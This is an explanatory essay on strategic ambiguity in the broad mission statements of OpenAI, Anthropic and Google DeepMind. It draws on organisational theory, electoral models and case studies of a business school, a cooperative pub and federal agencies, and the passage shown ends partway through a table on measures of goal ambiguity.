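# Strategic ambiguity in the missions of frontier AI developers

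## What is strategic ambiguity, and what missions are in question?

The mission of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", in the words of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad human-level ability, though definitions differ. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

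Suppose two people at OpenAI disagree about what to publish. One wants to release every model, including its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), because a technology can hardly benefit all of humanity while one company keeps it. The other wants to publish nothing that could help someone build a weapon, because the people it would kill are part of humanity too. The company cannot follow both policies for a model that is good at designing pathogens. Yet both people can cite the mission in good faith, and its wording does not settle the dispute. The Foundation's spending is a milder example of the same breadth. Its programmes under that one-sentence mission include curing diseases, technical work on the risks of AI, and help for civil society groups.

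Strategic ambiguity, a term used by scholars of organisational communication, is the deliberate use of wording that different audiences can read in different ways, to serve an aim of the speaker. It is an open question whether the term fits OpenAI and the other frontier AI developers (companies that build some of the most capable AI models). The question matters because developers use their missions to explain large decisions. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, presented the new legal structure in *The OpenAI Mission* as a better way to pursue the mission.

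### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

Philosophers of language use "ambiguous" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies it to almost any unclear wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness and generality. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bat" does. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Bald" has a single meaning, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A phrase is general if its meaning is clear but it leaves out a detail. For example, someone with three sisters who says "I'm visiting one of my sisters" is easy to understand but hasn't said which sister.

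A speaker can remove ambiguity by choosing one meaning, vagueness by setting a boundary, and generality by adding detail. Often none of this is necessary, because the context makes the meaning clear. In the encyclopedia's example, a waiter knows that a diner who orders filet mignon wants it cooked, while a butcher who hears the same order rightly hands over raw meat. Context does much less to clarify AI developers' missions. Nobody has distributed the benefits of AGI before, so readers can't rely on custom to work out what "benefits all of humanity" ordinarily involves.

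Most of the openness in that phrase is probably what philosophers call generality. People still call this "strategic ambiguity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the American policy of staying non-specific about Taiwan's status, which goes by that name. Organisational researchers use "ambiguity" just as loosely, and it can refer to multiple meanings, unclear boundaries or missing detail.

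### Intended ambiguity and ambiguous goals

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg brought the term "strategic ambiguity" into organisational research in 1984, arguing against the standard advice that managers should always aim for clarity. People in organisations have several goals, often conflicting ones, and Eisenberg held that wording open to interpretation can serve them better than precise wording. One benefit he listed was "unified diversity", in which people agree on an abstract statement while holding different views of what it requires.

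Goal ambiguity is the degree to which a goal leaves open what it means, what to do about it, how to measure it and what takes priority, whether or not anyone intended this. These four parts follow a scheme that Chun and Rainey devised for American federal agencies. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023), a review of 148 publications, describes the scheme. For example, a hospital's goal might be to improve the health of its city. Everyone understands the words, but they do not settle whether to open clinics or hire surgeons, whether to count deaths or visits, or whether children come before the elderly. A reader can establish what the goal leaves open from the hospital's documents, without knowing the motives of whoever wrote it.

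Motives may have little to do with why an organisation's goals are unclear. Cappellaro and colleagues trace one line of research back to James March, a theorist of organisational decision-making, who saw organisations as coalitions of people with inconsistent aims. For an AI developer, the coalition is the founders, staff, donors, investors and partners whose support it needs. On March's account, such a coalition normally produces unclear goals without anyone planning them, although he also noticed that people sometimes seek them out.

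Specialists do not agree on how to use the term. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, define strategic ambiguity as "ambiguity in the communication of goals", with no mention of intent. They studied a British business school that made internationalisation a strategic goal, whose unclear meaning different groups interpreted to suit their own interests. Eisenberg emphasised intention but, as Cappellaro and colleagues point out, he allowed that people can create ambiguity inadvertently and then use it. He also argued that strategic ambiguity arises between a speaker, a message and a listener, and is not an attribute of the message itself. Detailed and specific language can therefore leave a listener as unsure as a figure of speech can. If he was right, nobody can infer a founder's intentions from a mission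 statement alone.

A mission's wording alone doesn't show whether its ambiguity was deliberate. Suppose one founder writes a broad mission so that donors who disagree with each other will all give money. Another writes the same words in a hurry, or because nobody yet knows what the technology will do, and ten years later a successor finds them convenient. Cappellaro and colleagues cite a real example of the second case, Giroux's study of quality management. The name of this management practice came to mean many things without much collective intention, and its many meanings then helped the practice spread around the world. Deliberate vagueness can presumably also fail to win anyone over.

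Intent and effect therefore need different evidence. Letters, minutes and testimony from the time a mission was written can help show what its founders intended, but not whether the wording made any difference. Evidence of its effects comes from the record of later decisions, including how leaders justified them and who objected. Even if that record shows that a company benefited from broad wording, it does not follow that anyone planned the benefit.

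### Three missions

A mission is an organisation's short statement of its purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" on its page about itself, *Making AI systems you can rely on*. In *Finding humour in AI*, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

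All three companies have also worded their missions in other ways. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's corporate certificates and found that the earliest, from 2021, ended differently, with "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the mission as ensuring "that AI benefits everyone", and Google DeepMind has used nearly the same words about its own work. Both come close to OpenAI's current sentence. OpenAI's earlier wording, in its 2016 application for tax exemption, gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* dates the rephrasing to 2019, though the new sentence was already in the Charter in 2018.

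The quotation from the tax application comes from *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power. Lévesque calls the companies' stated aspirations "remarkably similar", but they differ in legal standing. Anthropic's mission appears in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company, while Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, states its mission on its website.

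### Nonprofits, capped-profit companies and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out its profits to the people who run or fund it. It can sell things and make money, but the law requires it to use its assets for a charitable purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general mainly oversee this. OpenAI's founders chose this form in 2015.

OpenAI devised the capped-profit company as the structure for its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Under a cap of ten times the investment, for instance, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary, it said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise enough capital while still serving its mission.

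A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders can receive dividends and sell their shares. The legal form does not cap their earnings. Its directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in the company's founding documents, though it is harder to say how much this duty requires in practice.

Since 2025, OpenAI's main business has been a PBC controlled by the nonprofit, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* gives both the same mission. Anthropic is also a PBC, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its public share offering. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps elect its board. Google DeepMind has no special legal form of its own. It is part of Google, and Lévesque describes Google's parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation.

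### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has used all three of these forms within about ten years. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the dates of its founding and its two changes of structure, and Matt O'Brien's Associated Press report *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) is the source for the events of 2026.

- 2015: OpenAI begins as a nonprofit.
- 2019: It creates a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with capped returns for investors.
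- 2023: In November the board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 2025: On 28 October OpenAI announces its recapitalisation, which makes the for-profit arm a PBC and renames the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.
- 2026: In May OpenAI defeats a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk after a jury finds that he sued too late, and in June it files confidential paperwork for a stock listing.

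### Two claims about broad missions

One claim is that broad missions made later changes easier. An organisation that had promised to benefit humanity could present each change as a new way of doing so, whereas one that had promised to publish all its research, or never to take investors, would have had to break or rewrite its promise. When OpenAI's leaders decided in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the planned public benefit corporation, for example, OpenAI told its staff and the public that "our mission remains the same".

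The mission stayed the same while much else changed, but this does not prove that the mission helped. OpenAI says it made the 2019 change because it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. That need might have pushed the company towards investors whatever its mission had been. Leaders can also amend a narrow mission, so a broad one may only save them the trouble and embarrassment of doing so. Showing that the broad wording helped would require evidence that it made a particular decision easier, for example by quieting an objection or persuading a partner to stay.

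The other claim is that broad missions weaken accountability. To hold a company to its purpose, someone outside its leadership must be able to compare what it did with what it promised, and penalise it if the two do not match. Broad wording makes that comparison harder. It also gives leaders deniability, because they can later say that a vague statement never meant what a listener took it to mean. Lévesque argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, despite their different legal forms, resolve tensions between mission and money in favour of money, and blames much of the pressure on the cost of building AI. The Associated Press raised a related worry days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026; in the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the company's filing "gives it wiggle room".

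Either claim could be true without the other. A broad mission might make it easier for a company to change its structure even if regulators kept firm control by other means, and OpenAI did negotiate with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it settled on its 2025 plan. Both claims could also be true even if nobody meant the mission to be vague. Comparing the companies is of limited use because all three missions are broad. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all become more commercial over time, the wording of their missions and their need for capital would explain the change equally well.

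## Why would leaders keep goals vague?

Management researchers defended vague goals decades before anyone founded a frontier AI company. James Brian Quinn, a professor at Dartmouth College's business school, gave one of the most detailed defences. He studied how ten large corporations, including General Motors and Xerox, changed their strategies, and published the study as three articles between 1977 and 1980 and as a book, *Strategies for change* (1980).

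### From vague concerns to firm commitments

Quinn used the term logical incrementalism for the way executives develop strategy in deliberate small steps, with broad goals that become specific late. Planning textbooks, by contrast, described an orderly sequence in which top managers set objectives, analysts compare ways of reaching them and the organisation carries out the best one. Quinn started from the belief that companies arrive at strategies as integrated wholes, as Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (2020) report in *Strategy Safari*. He interviewed chief executives to find out how, and found that formal planning explained little of it. In a later summary, *Managing strategies incrementally* (1982), he wrote that strategies tend to emerge as managers' decisions mix with outside events and slowly change what the key people agree on.

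Suppose the head of a carmaker starts to worry that fuel will become expensive. She has what Quinn's *Managing Strategic Change* (1980) calls "general concerns, vaguely felt". Before announcing any switch to small cars, she asks engineers and dealers for their views, outside the usual reporting lines, and avoids commitments she couldn't reverse. She then funds a small-engine project, which is cheap enough that few people object. She forms a committee that includes the managers whose factories would have to change. Two years later, once she has sales figures for a first small model, she announces that half of the company's cars will be small by a fixed date. These steps follow the prescriptions that Mintzberg and colleagues collected from Quinn's work.

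Some of Quinn's reasons for moving in steps are practical. An executive who waits gets better information. The parts of a large decision take different amounts of time, from years for a new engine to an afternoon for a price change. The company can learn from how customers and competitors react, and the people who know most about the problem have time to shape the answer. Other reasons are political. Small steps let an executive deal with resistance as it comes up and build the commitment she will need when the company carries out the strategy.

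### The harm in early precision

In *Strategic Goals: Process and Politics* (1977), Quinn argued against setting precise goals early, on the grounds that they centralise decisions. When the head of the carmaker announces that half the cars will be small, her subordinates conclude that their own ideas on the question no longer matter, and they stop telling her what they know. Quinn cited the organisational theorist Chris Argyris, who found that when company presidents introduced major decisions from the top, discussion was "less than open" and commitment "less than complete", though executives might assure the president otherwise.

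A precise goal also gives opponents something to unite against. Factory managers, dealers and engineers may dislike small cars for unrelated reasons, but they have no shared cause until the company announces a clear plan. According to Quinn's prescriptions in Mintzberg and colleagues, executives can often win agreement to a series of small programmes when a broad change of objective would meet too much opposition.

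Precise goals are also harder to change. Once the head of the carmaker has publicly promised a number and a date, her reputation and the careers of the people she put in charge depend on meeting them. If fuel then becomes cheap, she will find it hard to back down.

These arguments are about timing. Quinn wrote that executives "often purposely keep early goal statements vague", but that as they gather information or build agreement, they use their prestige or power to settle on a particular formulation. By then, parts of the strategy are already in operation. He advised them to introduce new aims soon afterwards to keep the new consensus from becoming rigid. He set no deadline for becoming specific, so executives must judge for themselves when they know enough.

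The management scholar Edward Wrapp had gone further in *Good Managers Don't Make Policy Decisions* (1967), an article that Quinn cites. He praised managers who give an organisation a sense of direction without ever publicly committing themselves to specific objectives. The head of the carmaker might never name a date if he or she followed that advice.

Quinn's evidence is limited. He relied heavily on interviews with the heads of large, successful companies. Without failed companies for comparison, it is hard to know whether vague goals contributed to their success or whether executives in trouble also keep goals vague. He restricted his findings to large organisations and to the ordinary management of change, although a crisis occurred at some stage in almost every strategy he investigated.

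Other research supports the observation that companies' goals are often unclear. Johnson's *Leadership, Symbolic Action and Strategic Change* (1989) cites studies in which managers disagreed about objectives or worked them out only afterwards, and Quinn's finding that objectives were unstated or very general. It is less certain that executives kept them vague on purpose. Johnson warned elsewhere that managers often endorse logical incrementalism, but that this doesn't show they practise it. A chief executive who improvised has good reason to remember it later as a deliberate approach.

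The theory also leaves unclear, as Mintzberg and colleagues pointed out, whether a leader takes small steps to find out what the strategy should be or to manoeuvre everyone else towards one she has already chosen. Quinn tried to combine the two, describing leaders who promote a vision that is itself still changing, but he also wrote of "selectively moving people toward a broadly conceived organizational goal". The difference matters to the people being moved. A dealer who argues with the head of the carmaker about small cars may change her mind if she is unsure, but if she decided long ago, he is arguing in vain without knowing it.

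### Coalitions that never settle their aims

Quinn's executives faced opposition because people in a company want different things. Richard Cyert and James March started from this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treats the firm as a coalition that includes managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. The members bargain over what the firm will do, and the bargaining covers both money and promises about policy. When they agree on an objective, it is usually vague, and they still disagree about what should follow from it.

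Cyert and March thought that firms seldom resolve these conflicts. Each department works on its own part of the problem. Managers accept results that are good enough on several goals, because the best possible result on one would damage another. They also attend to goals one after another. A factory under pressure from both goals may keep production steady one month and fill customers' special orders the next, without anyone ranking the two. A precise overall goal would force managers to rank them openly, which could be useful but could also break up the coalition.

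The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that people in government, too, can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. His example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals supported it because they wanted a stronger federal welfare programme, and conservatives supported it because it might reduce unions' demands for private pensions. If Congress had first tried to agree on the purpose of old-age insurance, it might not have extended it at all.

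Lindblom's case offers less support for vague missions than it might seem to. The liberals and conservatives disagreed about ends but agreed on a specific action, which both could read in the bill. People who rally to a vague mission agree on a phrase about ends and may disagree about every action that follows. If people can cooperate on specific actions for different reasons, a series of decisions that each member can accept may be enough to hold a coalition together without a shared statement of purpose.

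He also expected policy to advance by what he called "continual nibbling", with many participants adjusting to one another and nobody in overall charge. Quinn agreed about the small steps, but thought that in companies top executives combined them and directed them towards a final strategy. Mintzberg and colleagues remark that this gives everyone outside the top team only a minor role. Participants who adjust to one another can each block or amend a step, whereas under Quinn's scheme the leader decides how much of the direction other people see.

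### Eisenberg's three effects

Lindblom and Quinn were mainly interested in decisions, while Eisenberg's 1984 article was about the language people use. *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication* quotes a passage in which he describes speakers with conflicting goals as trying to do well enough on all of them rather than as well as possible on one. For example, a manager announcing a reorganisation may want to inform her staff, keep their goodwill and leave herself room to adjust the plan. The clearest announcement would meet the first goal but might undermine the other two.

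Eisenberg then claimed three effects for ambiguity. The best known is unified diversity. Suppose a university adopts "excellence in teaching" as a value. One lecturer takes it to mean small seminars, and another rigorous exams. Both can regard the value as their own without giving up their convictions. A rule that all classes must have fewer than fifteen students would please the first lecturer, but the second would object. In a later essay on cooperation between organisations, which Evans (2009) discusses in her review *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, Eisenberg even recommended coordinated action "in the explicit absence of agreement".

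Vague goals also make change easier, because an organisation can reinterpret a central phrase or metaphor while keeping the wording. If the university moves half its courses online, its leaders can present this as a new form of excellence in teaching. Staff who were attached to that value don't have to renounce it, and the leaders don't have to admit to a reversal. Vagueness also makes bad changes easier to explain, such as closing the library.

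The remaining effect is that ambiguity, in Eisenberg's words, "amplifies existing source attributions and preserves privileged positions". Listeners often fill the gaps in a vague statement using what they already think of the speaker. Staff who trust the university's president will assume that "excellence" covers what they care about, while staff who distrust her will assume that it means cuts. A leader with a good reputation therefore gains from ambiguity, and can keep that reputation more easily because vague statements supply few facts that could count against it.

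Vague goals also give leaders deniability. A university president who promised only excellence can answer complaints about a lecture for four hundred students by saying that she never promised small classes. Evans reports that Eisenberg gave the example of Oliver North, the American officer who used "plausible denial" when he testified to Congress in the 1980s. Subordinates rarely have this protection, because their superiors can usually demand a clear answer. They are also not always free to interpret a vague message as they like. The Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* describes a workplace where employees interpreted such messages as their managers told them to.

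Unified diversity and privilege therefore conflict, because vague wording leaves people free to hold their own views but also lets whoever has the authority to interpret it overrule them later. Evans notes that critics faulted Eisenberg for neglecting power and domination, and she asks for more work on the ethics of strategic ambiguity. The criticism seems fair for something like a company's mission, because the leaders who benefit from a vague statement are usually also the people who decide what it means.

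### When is an ambiguous statement dishonest?

*The Ethics of Strategic Ambiguity* (Paul and Strbiak, 1997) considers whether deliberate vagueness is ethical. The objection is that ambiguity may benefit the speaker and harm the listener. For example, a charity director might ask two donors for money. One wants to fund research into a disease, and the other wants to fund care for people who have it now. The director has already decided to spend everything on research, but she tells both donors that the money will "fight the disease". This is not a lie, but she expects the second donor to misunderstand it, and the gift depends on the misunderstanding. For that donor, this is hardly better than a lie, and the deception is harder to prove.

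A defender of ambiguity can reply that the director was wrong to hide what she knew, but that abstract statements need not hide anything. Suppose instead that she hasn't decided how much to spend on research, and she tells both donors that the charity will fight the disease and that its board will settle the research share next year. Her goal is as vague as before, but the donors know what they are funding, including that this share is undecided. Eisenberg's position allows for this. As Evans reads him, he valued ambiguity because it leaves room for different interpretations, but he did not want it to replace data or accurate information.

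The reply is sound but incomplete. It makes honesty depend on facts outside the statement, namely what the speaker had already decided and whether listeners realised that others understood the words differently. One rough test is whether the speaker would mind if the listeners compared their interpretations. The undecided director could let both donors discuss what she told them, whereas the director who has already made up her mind would prefer to keep them apart.

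An honest abstraction can become misleading. If the director decides on research in March but keeps using the old phrase until December, donors who give in the summer are in much the same position as the donor she deceived. A leader who benefits from vague wording has little incentive to notice when it has stopped being honest.

### What economists found in elections

Political candidates face a similar temptation. *The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1990) models a party in office that wants both to be re-elected and to carry out its preferred policies. Voters don't know exactly what the party wants, so they infer it from what they see the party do. When they can't see this clearly, the party loses fewer votes for moving away from what voters like and towards its own preferences. It may therefore choose procedures that make its preferences harder to pinpoint. The ambiguity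 in this model is in the party's conduct, and its slogans could still be clear.

Enriqueta Aragonès and Zvika Neeman modeled campaign promises in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (2000). Two candidates first choose an ideological position, and then each chooses how ambiguous to be about it. Voters dislike ambiguity, but candidates like it because a vague promise leaves the winner more freedom in office. Aragonès and Neeman showed that ambiguity can persist in equilibrium, where neither candidate would gain by changing course alone, because that freedom can be worth more to a candidate than the votes lost by being vague.

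A formula that is simpler than either model makes the price visible. Suppose a voter's ideal policy is *x*, and the voter's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between *x* and the policy that results. A candidate promises only that the policy will lie within *w* points of *m*, and the voter thinks every point in that range equally likely. The voter's expected dissatisfaction is then

(*x* − *m*)² + *w*²/3.

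The term (*x* − *m*)² measures a voter's disagreement with the middle of the range. Vagueness adds a loss of *w*²/3, which is the same for every voter, supporter or opponent. Widening the promise from 1 point either side of the middle to 3 points raises this loss from 1/3 to 3.

To voters who reason this way, vagueness only makes a candidate less appealing, which the candidate accepts for the sake of later freedom. Eisenberg thought vagueness could attract people. The difference is that the voters in the formula consider every policy the candidate might adopt, including those they would hate, whereas Eisenberg's listeners tend to assume a vague statement matches what they already believe.

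### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation's possible goals lie on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means giving away everything it makes and 10 means selling everything. Three backers hold positions at 2, 5 and 8. Each will support any goal within 2 points of their own position, so the backer at 2 accepts anything from 0 to 4, the backer at 5 accepts 3 to 7, and the backer at 8 accepts 6 to 10.

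The leader can't win over all three backers with a precise goal, because no number is both at most 4 and at least 6. She can win over two with a goal of 3.5, or a different two with a goal of 7. She might instead announce that the goal lies "between 2 and 8".

| What the leader announces | Backer at 2 | Backer at 5 | Backer at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal of 3.5 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| A goal of 5 | refuses | accepts | refuses |
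| A goal of 7 | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| "Between 2 and 8", if each expects their own position | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| "Between 2 and 8", if each expects the midpoint | refuses | accepts | refuses |

The vague statement wins everyone only if each backer expects the leader to end up at that backer's own position. If they all expect the midpoint, 5, it wins only one backer, as a plain goal of 5 would. Cautious backers make things worse for the leader. If backers use the formula above and accept dissatisfaction of up to 4, the square of their 2-point tolerance, a range from 2 to 8 keeps the middle backer, whose dissatisfaction is 3. A range from 1 to 9 would raise that to about 5.3 and lose the middle backer as well. Vagueness helps the leader when backers are hopeful, and a leader with a good reputation is more likely to have hopeful backers.

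Suppose all three join and the leader later chooses 7. The backer at 8 is pleased and the backer at 5 is barely content. The backer at 2 is 5 points away and would never have supported this goal. But 7 lies between 2 and 8, so the leader has kept her word, and that backer can't point to a promise she broke.

Any point the leader chose would have disappointed at least one of the three backers. The statement postponed that conflict until after they had contributed, and it left the leader to decide which of them would bear the loss. She could soften the loss by varying her approach across projects, for example by giving one product away and selling another, much as Cyert and March's factory alternates between its goals, but this doesn't work for decisions she cannot split.

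### What Quinn's advice takes for granted

It matters a great deal to the backer at 2 whether the choice of 7 is final. Quinn's executives tried to avoid irreversible commitments while they were still learning, by floating ideas they could withdraw and starting programmes they could cancel. If the leader tries 7 for a year and can go back to 4, the backer has lost a year. If 7 means selling the organisation's only building, the vague goal has let the leader take an irreversible step before anyone agreed to it. The case for working out the goal along the way is weakest for irreversible decisions, because nobody can use what they learn to correct them.

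The advice also assumes that goals eventually become specific. Quinn defended vague early statements as a stage on the way to commitments. A company may reasonably keep a broad purpose for decades, provided that it sets definite targets in budgets, policies or published plans, where people can object to them. If it never does, Quinn's reasons for delay become weaker, because an executive can't keep saying for ten years that precision would be premature. Wrapp's manager, who never commits in public, needs a different justification.

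Leaders must also answer to someone. Quinn doesn't list this among his prescriptions, but it was true of the companies he studied. Boards could dismiss their chief executives and shareholders could read the accounts, so both could judge them by profit even when the strategy was vague. When the vague goal is an organisation's reason for existing, people have no such separate measure, because they would have to judge its leaders by the same goal those leaders left vague.

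Some of Quinn's advice would be alarming without that check. He told managers to persuade their opponents where possible and to "coopt or neutralize serious opposition if necessary", and he counted choosing people among a top executive's ultimate controls. Lindblom relied on a different safeguard in government, where he thought every interest has a watchdog. Quinn credited him with the point that letting the watchdogs take part produces decisions everyone can live with. The backer at 2 would be much safer if they had a vote on the choice of 7 or still held some of the money.

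## What happens after an organisation adopts a vague goal?

The leader and the three backers in the worked example are invented, so they cannot show what real people do after agreeing to a vague goal. A few researchers have followed real organisations for years. In most of their cases, people got to work quickly under a vague goal but kept disagreeing about what it meant, which caused trouble when a decision needed a single answer.

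### A school that never agreed what "international" meant

Jarzabkowski and colleagues studied a British business school for three years, disguising its name and the exact dates. They conducted 34 interviews in three rounds, observed ten meetings and attended a three-day visit by an accrediting agency. The agency had earlier withheld full accreditation, partly because it thought the school's teaching was not international enough, and had said it would return.

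The school had set up a committee to write an internationalisation strategy. One participant admitted that, accreditation aside, "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school". Each group of staff had its own answer. Senior academics thought it meant publishing in international journals, which they already did. Junior academics liked working somewhere with an international name, as long as it took no time away from their research. Administrators wanted student exchanges and joint programmes with foreign schools, which would have expanded their jobs. Senior managers wanted prestige and saw accreditation as proof of it.

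The researchers sorted what people said in two ways. Speakers either argued from their own group's interests ("situated") or tried to accommodate everyone's ("accommodative"). They also either gave the goal one meaning ("narrow") or acknowledged several ("wide"). Combining these distinctions gives four rhetorical positions.

| Position | What the speaker does | Example from the school | Effect on joint action |
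|---|---|---|---|
| Situated-narrow | Equates the goal with the group's own work | A senior academic says research published abroad already makes the school international | None, since each group carries on as before |
| Situated-wide | Recognises other meanings but dismisses them | An administrator says three more publications would do nothing for the school's international standing | Gives people grounds to resist |
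| Accommodative-wide | Describes the goal so broadly that everyone's work fits | A senior manager says the goal is "to be a truly international school" | Keeps the peace but commits nobody |
| Accommodative-narrow | Accepts one specific meaning for the school's sake, for a time | Academics who dislike the agency's criteria agree that accreditation matters | People act together |

All the groups used all four positions, sometimes in a single conversation, and their interests did not change in three years. Before the agency's return visit, the dean sent staff "hymn sheets" with the points they should make, and told them "you need to get the words right". At rehearsals, when academics talked too much about their research, a coach steered them towards teaching. The school won its accreditation. The dean then named a national research assessment as one of the next challenges, and administrators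 accepted that exchanges would matter less for a while.

The staff had acted together without agreeing on a meaning, much as Eisenberg's idea of unified diversity would suggest. But the broad statements that everyone could endorse produced no joint work. Joint work began when senior managers gave the goal one specific meaning, with a date, an outside judge and a benefit for the whole school. Even then, the academics had agreed to little more than a performance. Managers had offered extra pay for teaching at partner schools abroad, but few academics wanted to do it, and some found the offer insulting.

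Jarzabkowski and colleagues think the vagueness still helped, because academics could go along with the managers' meaning for a while without giving up their own. That is plausible, but a school that had simply set out to win accreditation might have done just as well, and they had no such school for comparison. They also acknowledge that accreditation required only a brief commitment, which may make the case unusual.

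The dean's interpretation prevailed. One participant recalled that his presence at a planning day constrained the discussion because everyone knew how much he wanted accreditation. He could decide what the school told the agency, but he couldn't make professors teach in France.

People may also use vagueness differently as a strategy develops. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, also about a business school's internationalisation strategy, describes staff who appealed to common values to protect their own interests or to invite others to take part. At other times they temporarily adopted particular values to suit one audience.

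### How a vague plan overloads an organisation

The business school avoided the problems a vague goal can cause because its staff had to act together only briefly. In *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*, Abdallah and Langley (2014) studied a cultural organisation that tried to carry out an ambiguous strategic plan over a longer period. The ambiguity helped at first, as people acted on their own interpretations of the plan. Over time, though, the activity it encouraged led to "internal contradiction and overextension".

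A vague goal can motivate staff and also bring their projects into conflict. For example, a hypothetical museum has a plan to "bring art to everyone". The curators organise touring exhibitions, the education staff start a programme for schools, and the digital team begins to photograph the whole collection. All three teams work hard because each is doing what it already believed in. The director has no grounds for refusing any of the projects, since they all fit the plan. If each project needs 40 per cent of the money for new work, the museum has committed 120 per cent of it. The curators also want to send away paintings that the digital team needs in the studio, and both teams can cite the plan.

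A plan that put touring first would have disappointed two of the teams at the start, before they had hired anyone or made promises to schools. They put effort into the vague plan because it postponed that choice. Abdallah and Langley suggest that this can lead to a cycle in which an ambiguous strategy helps an organisation develop, then breaks down, and the organisation reorients itself.

*Strategic ambiguity*, a research review by Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues (2025), describes other cases that followed a similar course. At an organisation called GenCo, middle managers first adapted a vague strategy to their departments' needs, but as the vagueness continued, departments carried out the strategy inconsistently. At a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, loosely defined roles helped people from different disciplines work together, but some of them later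 found the lack of guidance stressful and struggled to make decisions.

A vague project can also drag on without anyone deciding what it is. *Escalating indecision* (Denis and colleagues, 2011) examines this problem. One of its cases, as Selivanovskikh and colleagues summarise it, was a hospital merger in which ambiguity reduced conflict early on but later frustrated people because it was unclear who would get which resources. Their review lists a "self-perpetuating network of indecision" among the long-term effects of using ambiguity to stay flexible.

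A merger could get stuck like this if only one of two hospitals can keep its heart surgeons. Both can support the merger until somebody says which one. At any meeting, postponing the question is safer than answering it, and every month of planning makes the project more embarrassing to abandon. In a case like this, executives' support depends on never committing themselves, whereas Quinn expected them to do so eventually.

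### A pub with vague bylaws and vague job descriptions

Edenfield (2018), in *The Burden of Ambiguity*, studied a cooperative pub, called Owen's House in the paper, where vagueness was harmful in one document and helpful in another. Customers owned shares in the pub, and its workers managed it together with an elected board. The founders disliked top-down management, and their job descriptions reflected this. The lead bartender was to "have some skills as a manager" and use them "in the most nonhierarchical way".

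In April 2014 the pub nearly closed. Three people with overlapping roles had all been handling stock and bookkeeping, while other work went undone. Some bills went unpaid because nobody was ultimately responsible for making sure they were paid, even though it was clear who was supposed to pay them. The board and the workers replaced the three roles with two co-managers and wrote detailed descriptions of their duties. One description was five pages long, compared with one page for the lead bartender's job previously.

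The co-managers would supervise other workers, and directors argued fiercely about whether this was compatible with the bylaws, which committed the pub to "collective worker management". They recognised that they should update the bylaws, but that required a vote of the members, and they never held one. Instead, they came to read the phrase as support for collective management in a general sense, which two supervisors could satisfy. They never formally recorded this new interpretation.

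Edenfield regards this as a success for ambiguity, since it let the board act quickly and may have saved the business. But the vague wording also weakened the owners' control. The vote existed so that they could decide on changes of this kind, and a new reading of two or three words made it seem unnecessary. If the bylaws had said that no worker may supervise another, the board would have had to hold the vote or openly break the rule.

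Edenfield suggests that vague wording works better when it guides a group than when it tells one person what to do, and better for abstract values than for concrete tasks. Small organisations may also tolerate it more easily, because people can settle questions by talking every day. These are reasonable hypotheses, but they rest on a study of one pub that drew on five interviews, documents and meetings. Edenfield worked at the pub and sat on its board, which gave unusual access but also a stake in the outcome.

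### Goal ambiguity in American federal agencies

Case studies like these can show how vagueness works, but to learn how often it helps or harms, researchers need to measure it in many organisations at once. In *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) developed measures for four dimensions of goal ambiguity. In a companion article, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), they compared the scores with employees' answers to questions about managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality in a government survey from 2000.

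Lee's (2006) doctoral thesis explains three of the measures and applies them to 115 agencies. Researchers can measure the remaining dimension, mission comprehension, by asking staff. *Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector* did this using a 2005 survey of federal employees.

| Dimension | What the goal leaves open | Measure | Main finding on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
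| Mission comprehension | What the mission means | Employee survey, in the later study | No link among the main findings |
| Directive | What to do about it | Pages of rules the agency issued per page of law it administers | Worse on all four measures |
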